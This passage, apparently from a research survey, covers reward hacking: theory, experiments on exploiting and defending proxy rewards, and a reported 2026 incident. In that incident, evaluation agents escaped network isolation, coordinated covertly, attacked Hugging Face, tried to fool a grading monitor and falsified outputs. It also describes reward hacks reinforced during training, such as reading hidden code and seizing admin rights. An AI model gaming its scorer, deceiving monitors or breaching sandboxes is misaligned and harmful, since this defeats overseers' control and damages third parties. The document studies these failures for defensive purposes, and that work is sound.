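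The converse fails. Suppose rewards depend only on actions, and two policies each repeat a single action. Then each policy's return is the same under every transition model. A pair of such rewards can be hackable on these two policies, but no error in the transition model can reverse how either reward ranks them.

The theorem on open policy sets does carry over to transition models, with a new proof. Returns are no longer linear in the quantity that varies, but they are still ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities. The proof compares the directions in which the two returns increase fastest at each policy. If these directions differ at any policy, a small step can raise one return and lower the other; otherwise, the two models rank all policies identically. World models that are neither trivial nor equivalent to the true model are therefore exploitable, and the theorem on rewards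 follows as a special case.

For finite policy sets, a safe but imperfect model is not guaranteed to exist. The counterexample is mild, because all its transition models rank the three policies the same way, so a wrong model cannot reverse their order. But none of these models ranks some of the policies as equal while still distinguishing others.

A more practical result limits how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let q be the largest total variation distance between the two models' next-state distributions, which is the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any set of next states. A pair of models is ε-exploitable if they disagree about two policies by more than ε in both directions. This cannot happen if

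1/(1 − λ) ≤ ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/q)].

With q = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires a model a hundred times more accurate.

The bound is tight. In the example that attains it, one state gives a reward of 1 per step, and another gives no reward and has no exit. In the first state, one action is safe and the other leads to the worthless state with probability q, but the world model swaps the two actions. At q = 0.01 and λ = 0.99, always taking the safe action returns 100 and always taking the other returns about 50, so an agent that trusts the model loses about half its return because of a one-percentage-point error in the transition probabilities.

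Balachander and colleagues' guarantee for zero-sum games does not cover errors in the transition model, because these can change which plays occur and how often.

### How the assumptions compare with those of graph games

Part of the hackability theorem applies directly to graph games, although neither literature draws the connection. Suppose one player owns every vertex and two non-trivial rewards are equivalent over all her stochastic policies. By linearity, the true discounted payoff of each play is then a fixed increasing linear function of its proxy payoff. Giving some vertices to an opponent doesn't change that relation, so a strategy that is optimal against him under the proxy is also optimal under the true reward. For any other non-trivial pair of rewards, a player who controlled every move could change her policy in a way that raises the proxy payoff but lowers the true one. If she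 owns only some of the vertices, whether she can make such a change depends on the opponent.

The theories differ most in what they assume about the agent:

| Approach | Assumption about the agent | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hackability | None | Whether some proxy improvement lowers the true return |
| Steepest ascent | Follows one particular path | Where further training may start to do harm |
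| Omitted attributes | Optimises a fixed proxy completely | When the final utility must be low |
| Leader-follower game | Responds within ε of its proxy optimum | The worst true payoff it may cause |
| Zero-sum game | None | The true payoff that the designer can guarantee |

Hackability and zero-sum games both avoid assumptions about the agent, but hackability does not measure how much true return the agent can lose. If two policies have true returns of 10 and 9.99 and the proxy reverses their order, the pair is hackable, although an agent that chooses between them can lose at most 0.01. The pair would also be hackable if the second return were −1,000. A zero-sum value or a calculation of the worst near-optimal play would distinguish the two cases, but the designer would need numerical true rewards to compute either.

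Hackability also doesn't imply that training will find the harmful change. Skalse and colleagues stress this, and add that their definition counts some disagreements that hardly matter. For example, a policy with a low proxy return and an enormous true return makes a pair hackable, but an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a solution to climate change. They suggest weighting each disagreement by the probability of encountering it during training, which would require a theory of the path that training takes.

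## Controlled experiments on exploiting and defending proxy rewards

Experiments are needed to show whether training finds the harmful policy changes that theorems can prove exist. In these controlled experiments, researchers know the true reward but withhold it from the agent, so they can track both rewards as the agent improves on the proxy. Studies from 2022 measured how agents exploit faulty proxies, and later studies added an adversary to training to prevent this.

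### Larger networks and abrupt losses

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulated environments. They trained policy networks on each proxy, with parameter counts spanning two to four orders of magnitude, and scored them by the true reward. They used standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) in the traffic and epidemic environments.

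| Environment | True reward | Fault in the proxy | Did larger networks lose true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Same | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
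| Epidemic | Low health, economic and political costs | Gives health too little weight | No |
| Epidemic | Same | Ignores political cost | Yes, abruptly |
| Atari game | Points, smooth movement | Gives smoothness too little weight | No |
| Atari game | Points | Rewards survival without shooting | No |
| Blood glucose | Low cost to the patient | Measures health risk only | Yes, gradually |

In the traffic case where the proxy reward is average speed, the agent controls cars that join a motorway from a slip road. Small networks learned to merge, which slows the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road so that the motorway traffic could keep moving. Suppose merging slows 20 cars to 90 km/h, while stopping one car lets the other 19 drive at 100 km/h. Stopping the car raises the average speed from 90 to 95 km/h, but that car never arrives.

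Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. The three-vertex example also had one, when the agent's discount factor passed 0.8 and its true reward per step fell from 2 to 0. In both cases a small increase in capability makes a different behaviour the best available or the best the agent can find. A designer who extrapolates from smaller networks would not predict the change.

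A drop in true reward may not show up in the proxy reward either. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent control acceleration more precisely, its proxy reward stayed about the same while its true reward fell. With the Atari proxy that undervalues smoothness, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it, as expected from the early-stopping theory.

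The glucose case is the least convincing example of hacking. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. This counts as a failure only if cost is the true reward. Liu and colleagues later used the same simulator but treated cost as the proxy and a blood-glucose measure as the true reward.

A proxy can correlate well with the true reward and still be hacked. Across 30 runs of each policy, Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most environments where hacking occurred, though it was weaker for trained policies than for policies early in training. Correlation measured before optimisation is therefore a poor predictor of the behaviour that optimisation will produce.

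Pan and colleagues also tried to detect hacking without using the true reward, by comparing a policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent, and every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. They add that an agent trained against such a detector would learn to evade it, so the detector would have to withstand deliberate evasion.

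### Over-optimising a learned reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the same problem in language models, where the prompt is the state and the response is the action. Human judgements are too expensive for thousands of measurements, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 per cent of those pairs.

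They optimised against each proxy with reinforcement learning (PPO) and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They measured how far the policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000.

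Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in true reward followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where the constants α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses the whole gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and loses the gain at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

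Best-of-n sampling moves away from the initial policy very slowly as n grows. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, its true reward peaks at about 1,400 samples per prompt, and the gain doesn't disappear until about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data.

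Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. When the proxy increases, the true reward then rises by half as much on average. A fall requires another kind of error, such as errors that grow where the reward model has little data.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the harm, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) considers how the KL budget should vary with the number of comparisons. Penalizing KL divergence during training worked only as early stopping. It halted the policy sooner but did not raise the true reward at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

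Their findings differ from those of Pan and colleagues in one respect. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion, and the true reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This may be because Pan and colleagues trained every network from scratch, so its size affected which behaviours it could discover, while both language models already wrote competent responses. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The gold model is also a reward model of the same type as the proxies, so the set-up may miss ways in which human judgement differs from a learned reward.

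### Have the patterns held in newer language models?

The same rise and fall occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on human comparisons without first fitting a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the true reward and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these algorithms, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so greater capability does not make every kind of exploitation worse.

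Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three tasks with known exploits. Sycophancy means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Length bias means earning reward by writing more. Code gaming means passing the visible tests without solving the problem. On one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary PPO had these effects:

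| Measure | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 |
| Response length (tokens) | 142 | 341 |
| Overlap with reference summaries | 22.8 | 24.1 |
| Code-gaming rate | 3.8% | 56.9% |
| Held-out programming tests passed | 31.6% | 37.1% |

The other two models gave similar results. Optimisation made every exploit more common but also improved the corresponding measure of usefulness, so whether the true reward fell depends on how much the designer minds the exploits, as in the theory of proxies that omit some attributes.

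Beigi and colleagues also plotted proxy reward against true performance during training. The length-bias curve had the familiar early peak and steady decline. Under sycophancy, the two measures rose together for a long time before separating. In code gaming, they separated early and abruptly, and true performance fell below its starting level. This abrupt separation resembles Pan and colleagues' phase transitions, but over training time instead of network size. The fall in true performance is hard to reconcile with the higher pass rate in the table, unless the curve measures something other than held-out tests.

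By then, a high proxy reward was a poor sign of quality. Among code responses with a proxy reward above 0.85, Beigi and colleagues counted 303 verified exploits and 2 genuine solutions.

These experiments support the general pattern but do not show how it changes with scale, because all three models are small by 2026 standards and too similar in size to test whether larger policies exploit more. Larger reward models have been tested in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, where Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked three leading models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters and succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on each. Larger reward models may withstand ordinary optimisation for longer, as Gao and colleagues found, but even the largest of these was vulnerable to a search for its errors.

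### Training against the worst correlated reward

One defence assumes that the proxy is wrong only to a limited degree. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, introduced the assumption that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under a reference policy. Liu and colleagues' guarantee relies on this assumption. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy. In the traffic example, the reference policy is typical human driving.

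Their remedy is occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). With z again for the policy's gain in proxy reward and D for its divergence from the reference policy, ORPO maximises

z − √(1 − r²) · √D.

Liu and colleagues instead train the policy to maximise the worst-case gain in true reward,

r·z − √(1 − r²) · √(D − z²).

ORPO penalises every change in behaviour, while the max–min objective exempts the part explained by the rise in proxy reward. The max–min penalty is also heavier relative to the proxy when the correlation is weak. Its relative weight is 3.2 at r = 0.3, compared with 0.95 for ORPO, but the two weights are nearly equal at r = 0.9.

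To derive the worst case, Liu and colleagues let L be the new policy's frequency for each state and action divided by the reference policy's. The new policy's return under a reward R is then the reference policy's average of L·R, so the return and the constraints on R are averages over the same distribution. They solve the minimisation with three Lagrange multipliers, one each for the correlation, mean and spread of the reward. If P is the proxy and both rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the solution is equivalent to

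R* = r·P − √(1 − r²) · (L − 1 − zP) / √(D − z²).

The correlation fixes the first term. In the second, nature lowers the reward wherever the new policy acts more often than the rise in proxy reward explains. This solution is the global minimum, not just a local one, even though the set of permitted rewards isn't convex, because the free part of the reward has a fixed length, √(1 − r²), and does the most damage when it points directly against the unexplained change in behaviour. This gives the worst reward in a single formula, unlike the max–min linear programme for a convex set of rewards.

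For example, suppose the reference policy takes actions A, B and C equally often, their proxy rewards are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and r = 0.6. Then only two true reward functions meet the constraints.

| Policy | Gain under the worse reward | Gain under the better reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.17 | 1.30 |
| ORPO: 73% A, 27% B | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Max–min: 67% A, 33% B | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Always taking A maximises the proxy. The max–min policy nearly triples the guaranteed gain, but if the true reward is the better of the two, it gains 0.81 less than always taking A.

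### The price and limits of the max–min policy

This method is no longer exact when applied to a large problem. Liu and colleagues estimate L with a discriminator, a neural network trained to distinguish the two policies' states and actions, and improve the policy with PPO. They therefore train the policy against an estimate of the worst case defined by the formula, and the resulting policy may be only a local optimum.

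They compared the max–min policy with ORPO on versions of Pan and colleagues' traffic, epidemic and glucose tasks, a grid world in which the agent waters tomatoes, and a language model. For the language model, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and the true reward was a reward model with 8 billion. The table shows gains over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the reward, averaged over five training runs.

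| Environment | True gain, ORPO | True gain, max–min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max–min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Epidemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max–min policy had the better worst case in every environment, but its true gain was smaller than ORPO's in three of them, by about a quarter in traffic and tomato watering and about a third for the language model. In the epidemic environment, the max–min policy improved on the reference policy, while ORPO ended up below it, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' own definition. ORPO also had an advantage in this comparison because its tuning used the true reward, which a designer would not have.

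All the worst-case values for the max–min policies are negative. But the reference policy has a gain of exactly 0 over itself under every permitted reward, so the best possible worst-case value is at least 0. Training must therefore have failed to reach the max–min optimum, unless the policy network could not imitate the reference policy or the estimates are very inaccurate. The trained policies are more robust than ORPO's, but they are not guaranteed to beat the reference policy they started from.

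Some of the improvement came from estimating L more accurately. When Liu and colleagues trained ORPO's discriminator as thoroughly as their own, ORPO's worst case in the glucose task improved from −27.5 to −8.8. In tomato watering, it reached −1.1, better than the max–min policy's −1.4.

These figures, like the guarantee, leave out states and actions that the reference policy never visits. In tomato watering, the max–min policy spent about 1 step in 100,000 there, and the better-trained ORPO spent about 3 in 100,000. The max–min policy is therefore safer than ORPO only if the reward there could fall below about −13,500 standard deviations. In the epidemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator found no unvisited states, but it may have failed to recognise rare events.

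The choice of r matters even more. Liu and colleagues trained traffic policies at nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and only those trained at 0.3 and 0.4 earned more true reward than the reference policy. In the epidemic experiment, only policies trained at 0.7 or above did. Assuming too weak a correlation makes the policy guard against implausible rewards, while assuming too strong a correlation makes it rely too heavily on the proxy. Liu and colleagues choose r without the true reward by comparing the policies' worst-case returns. They also suggest estimating r from a sample of actions with known true rewards, or minimising the largest regret over possible values of r.

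The experiments tested a second way to make the adversary less extreme, which requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. In traffic, the resulting policy's true gain was 16.5, almost as high as ORPO's. Its guarantee over all permitted rewards was positive, at 0.20, when those rewards were built from the proxy's features, but fell to −0.12 when they were built from the true reward's features, one of which the proxy lacked. The narrower set of rewards reduces ordinary performance less, but protects the designer only if she has listed the right features.

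### A learned attack on the reward model

The max–min method makes the policy cautious and leaves the proxy unchanged, whereas Bukharin and colleagues repair the proxy. They train an adversarial language model to find responses that the reward model overrates, add those responses to the reward model's training data as bad examples, and retrain it from scratch.

The attacker does not know the true reward, so a second reward model stands in for it. Let R₁ be the score from the model under attack and R₂ the score from the second model, both scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker maximises

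R₁ − κR₂,

with κ usually above 1, provided that R₁ exceeds the average score of the initial policy's responses to the same prompt. Responses that fail this condition get a large penalty. At κ = 2, a response that scores 1.5 on the first model and −2 on the second earns the attacker 5.5.

In a test with a gold reward model, an attack counted as a success if the response scored above average on the proxy but at least 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold model. The trained attacker succeeded on all 128 test prompts. An ordinary policy trained for three times the optimal number of steps succeeded on about 1 per cent, so ordinary over-optimisation is a poor guide to how badly a reward model can fail. Many of the errors the attacker exposed in large reward models were crude, such as high scores for text without punctuation.

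This attacker is still not a true worst case. Reinforcement learning finds a local optimum, and the objective steers it away from errors that the two reward models share. If both give a worthless response a score of 3, the attacker earns 3 − 2 · 3 = −3 and learns to avoid it. The attack stopped working after two rounds of retraining, but other exploits may remain. Similarly, in Dorfman and Zwick's example, a guard who defends against one optimal exploiter loses to another.

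Even so, policies could train on the repaired reward model for three times as many steps before hacking appeared, and they performed better as a result. Bukharin and colleagues use disagreement between reward models to find bad examples instead of penalising it throughout training, because disagreement had almost no correlation with true quality for ordinary responses (−0.05) but a correlation of −0.70 for the attacker's responses.

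### A hacker against an auditor

Beigi and colleagues argue that a policy can eventually find its way around a repaired reward model, and that the defence should therefore check responses throughout training. Their method has two stages. In the first, a "hacker" and an "auditor" train against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The hacker is a language model that maximises

R + c·log A − b·KL,

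where R is the proxy reward, A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, KL is the divergence from the initial policy, and b and c are positive weights. The hacker therefore looks for responses that score well, pass the audit and still read like normal text.

The auditor is a small neural network that reads the reward model's internal activations. It learns from preferred human-labelled responses as genuine examples and from some of the hacker's responses as exploits. A hacker response counts as an exploit if its reward is well above that of the preferred response and its activations differ from the rejected response's in a direction unlike the usual direction of improvement. The auditor also trains again on old exploits that it failed to detect, which makes it less likely to specialise against the latest hacker.

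In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward R·Aᵞ, with γ set to 2 or 3. In a test on high-reward responses, A averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a genuine response with the average A would keep 79 per cent of its reward, and an exploit with the average A would keep 4 per cent. The formula works as intended only if R is positive, because multiplying a negative reward by a small number raises it.

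The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' retraining | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retraining on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

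The auditor reduced helpfulness by only 0.6 points compared with PPO and improved performance on the programming tests. The KL penalty reduced helpfulness by 9.1 points and prevented less exploitation. Bukharin and colleagues' method reduced helpfulness by 6.4 points here, although it improved performance in their own experiments. Beigi and colleagues attribute its weaker protection to biases that both of its reward models learned from the same data. The fourth row used the same hacker as the auditor, so the difference between the last two rows suggests that continuous auditing adds something beyond better training examples. Independent replication would make these results more convincing, since researchers rarely tune rival methods as carefully as their own.

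Exploitation also transferred between tasks. In a separate test, a hacker trained only on code gaming raised the sycophancy rate from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent. Auditing transferred less consistently. An auditor trained on length bias reduced sycophancy from 72.4 to 42.1 per cent, but one trained on sycophancy reduced code gaming only from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent. A designer therefore can't count on an auditor to catch types of exploits it wasn't trained on.

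The hacker, like Bukharin and colleagues' attacker, is a local optimum found by gradient training, and its KL penalty keeps its output close to normal text. Beigi and colleagues expect the frozen auditor to withstand ordinary training because it has already faced a hacker that tried to evade it. But in leader-follower terms, freezing the auditor commits the designer to a new proxy, R·Aᵞ, which the policy then trains against. The rate of code gaming was 18.4 per cent, nearly five times the rate before reinforcement learning, so this proxy is still exploitable. A stronger test would train a new hacker against the frozen auditor with a much weaker KL penalty. Even that would give only a lower bound on the damage a better optimiser could do, whereas the value of a zero-sum game is an upper bound on the damage any opponent can do.

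## Reward hacking observed in training and evaluation

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can compare the proxy with a true reward they chose themselves, but developers of commercial AI systems have only automated graders' scores, records of what the models did, and people who judge afterwards whether a model earned a high score honestly. Two cases from the summer of 2026, both involving OpenAI models, show how difficult those judgements are and how well the game-theoretic models fit such cases.

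### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, its measured time horizon depended heavily on how cheating was treated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The model sometimes obtained information about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

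| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The last row uses the proxy score without correction, and its estimate is at least 24 times that of the first row. This ratio does not measure lost true reward. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. All three estimates also count undetected cheating as success, which overstates ability. METR considers none of them robust, and it relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art.

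METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. A game graph would therefore have to include the wording in its states.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task requires an agent to break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work offline and separately, but some got around the network controls and left messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts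 AI models and datasets.

Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models are comparable in scale, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so size alone doesn't explain the difference in their shares. The shares also depend on how many copies of each model OpenAI launched.

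The agents sought information about the scorer more than answers to the tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. However, they inferred from the paper that introduced ExploitGym that a model would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. They spent days trying to deceive this model, but OpenAI had not implemented the check. METR concludes that the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the computed flags.

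METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The classifier labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It classified the scorer as the main motive for around 60 agents and the solutions or records as the main motive for roughly 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

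Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. In its technical report, OpenAI says that no model has produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. These make up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability. If that estimate and OpenAI's count are both right, models have produced correct answers for at least 70 tasks that have no intended solution, and some passes on this benchmark would then have been hacks even before the incident.

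Some agents also tried to hide what they had done. At least 96 of METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts contain falsified outputs. These all appear to be small tests, and the agents said they were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than human reviewers. OpenAI says none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received or OpenAI is referring to other attempts.

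### How training rewarded the behaviour

OpenAI traced the agents' methods back to their training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent found a way to read the library and copied it into its answer, which earned a positive reward and reinforced the behaviour. In another task, a social media post had to show a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent obtained administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and again received a positive reward.

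OpenAI then reviewed the written reasoning from earlier training runs. Cheating became more common over the runs that contributed to the incident, and probing of the surrounding infrastructure also increased in one of them. The total amount of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but its more serious forms rose sharply. These trends point in the same direction as Beigi and colleagues' experiments, in which reinforcement learning made code gaming much more common, and *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, in which models often learned to exploit loopholes built into four test environments.

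Most of the cheating that OpenAI found was looking up answers on public websites or in the version history of code. OpenAI points out that users often want the model to find a shortcut, which makes cheating hard to distinguish from acceptable shortcuts during training. Even the people who are supposed to define the true reward are therefore uncertain what it is.

### Moves missing from the graph

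The game models assume that the graph is finite and that the designer knows it. Both cases are consistent with a finite graph, since a computer with limited memory and an agent with a limited budget have only finitely many states, though far too many to list. The incident contradicts the second assumption. OpenAI knew that the evaluation included a service for installing software but had not anticipated its use as a message board, and the agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities in the service.

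In the game between the guard and the exploiter, the guard moved from a to b, the exploiter returned the token to a, and the guard averaged 2. Suppose the exploiter also has an edge from b to a vertex with a self-loop of −10, and the guard doesn't know about it. She still moves to b, the exploiter takes the edge, and she averages −10. If she had known about the edge, she would have looped at a and averaged 1. Balachander and colleagues' guarantee against small errors doesn't apply here, because its proof requires every play in the real game to exist in the modelled one.

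Giving the exploiter more moves in a zero-sum game can lower the value the designer can guarantee, but never raise it. If her model omits some of the exploiter's moves, the value she computes is therefore an upper bound on what she can guarantee, although she wanted a lower bound. She could add one vertex to represent everything outside the model and give it the worst reward she can imagine. But there might be an unknown move to that vertex wherever the agent can act, so nearly every strategy would have the same worst case and the model would no longer help her choose between them.

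A more useful assumption is that only a limited number of defences can fail together. OpenAI's new security design assumes that any single workload, service or machine could be compromised, and places several independent controls around each. A designer can use a graph to check whether an agent that breaks one control still faces another. The incident can't show that the controls will fail independently, and a shared weakness would defeat the purpose of having several.

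Because the agents could communicate, the designer also could not analyse each one separately. She can model two isolated agents with 1,000 states each as two graphs of 1,000 vertices, but if they can influence each other, she needs up to a million vertices for the pair. With about 1,200 agents, as there were here, the joint graph could be far larger.

### A fixed reward and a mistaken belief about it

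Treating the scorer as fixed during the evaluation seems reasonable. But the leader-follower model assumes that the follower knows its own payoff and the leader's strategy, and the agents had wrong beliefs about the scorer. Training can adapt an agent to a reward it doesn't understand, but an agent's weights don't change during an evaluation, so its behaviour depends on what it has already learned and what it infers about the scorer.

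Believing in a stricter scorer deterred the agents from submitting the computed flags, but it didn't make them solve the tasks honestly, which many couldn't have done anyway. It also gave them a reason to attack other systems for information. A designer who relies on a threat therefore has to consider which responses it makes attractive, including those outside her graph.

On an impossible task, every strategy that follows the rules earns zero proxy reward, so a proxy maximiser loses no reward by breaking them unless the scorer also penalises the attempt. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping. Suppose a pass is worth 1, stopping is worth s and an attempt to cheat succeeds with probability p. The agent stops only if s is greater than p. If the grader can't tell an impossible task from a hard one, the agent will also give up on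 any solvable task where its chance of success is below s. OpenAI may often face this problem, because 198 tasks without a correct answer are not necessarily all impossible.

### Patches and the order of moves

The reward changes during training. OpenAI says that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some still slip through. It plans to add reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour and to set severity thresholds for intervening during a training run.

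Repeatedly patching the reward makes it unclear who commits first. The designer sets a reward, the policy adapts, she finds a hack and changes the reward, and the policy adapts again. If she decided in advance how to respond to each kind of hack, that rule is her strategy and she is still the leader, because a strategy may depend on the history of play. OpenAI's planned thresholds would come close to this. If she improvises each patch after seeing the hack, she is responding to the policy as much as it is responding to her. The adversarial Stackelberg value then doesn't apply, because it assumes that she commits first.

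The days before the attack followed the second pattern. An alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' activity, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. After the shared service failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, removed the agents' shared login details from new work and blocked the weaknesses it had found. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to use the service as a message board. OpenAI notes that the research model had trained while an earlier message board was available. The patch removed that board, but the model's policy still reflected what training had reinforced. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

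Patching most hacks may also achieve less than the proportion suggests. Suppose ten hacks each earn more proxy reward than honest work, and the designer finds and patches each independently with probability 0.9. On average only one remains, but there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one does, and a perfect proxy maximiser would hack if any remained. The remaining hacks will also tend to be the hardest to detect. METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggests OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. It warns that if future models show much less visible misbehaviour, this could be a reason for greater concern, since they may have learned to evade the monitoring.

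### Imperfect optimisers can still do damage

The agents were far from optimal. They overlooked the easiest route to a perfect score, predicted system resets from patterns that weren't there, and sometimes impersonated one another by accident. One agent appears to have permanently ended its own run with a risky experiment. They still broke into another company's production systems. A designer would therefore have been wrong to assume that the agents optimised exactly, and also wrong to rely on their clumsiness.

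Balachander and colleagues' ε-best responses allow for such agents, but the designer has to choose ε. ExploitGym tasks score 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If an agent could have passed by submitting a computed flag but ended with nothing, it fell short of its best response by 1. Setting ε that high covers the full range of the payoff and returns the designer to the zero-sum game. METR did not establish what the agents finally submitted, so their shortfalls are unknown. Many of the most active agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something external ended their runs.

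OpenAI's findings support a link between capability and exploitation, at least within these tasks. Agents could be more likely to join the message board when their task was harder or when they had used more reasoning tokens. The findings don't show whether extra reasoning made agents better at maximising the score or just gave them more time to find the message board.

### Runs that end

Real runs have limited budgets and usually earn their reward at the end, so neither the mean payoff nor the discounted sum describes them well. A single reward of 1 after n steps averages 1/n per step, which tends to zero as n grows. Value iteration computes totals for a fixed number of moves, which are a closer match. In the running example, both players behaved differently when few moves remained, and so did some of the ExploitGym agents. The agents that coordinated the work looked for others with little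 budget left and urged them to run experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing.

A longer horizon also gave agents more opportunity to exploit the environment, as in the three-vertex example, where the hack lost reward at first but gained more later. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to probe their environment the longer they were allowed to work. Evaluations with short time limits may therefore miss this behaviour.

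The message board extended the horizon beyond any one run. The agent that started the board later passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then organised hundreds of others. METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably have missed. A designer who models each run separately would set the horizon too short, but the investigation covered only a few days and can't show how the agents would behave over an unlimited horizon.

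### Do the agents maximise the proxy?

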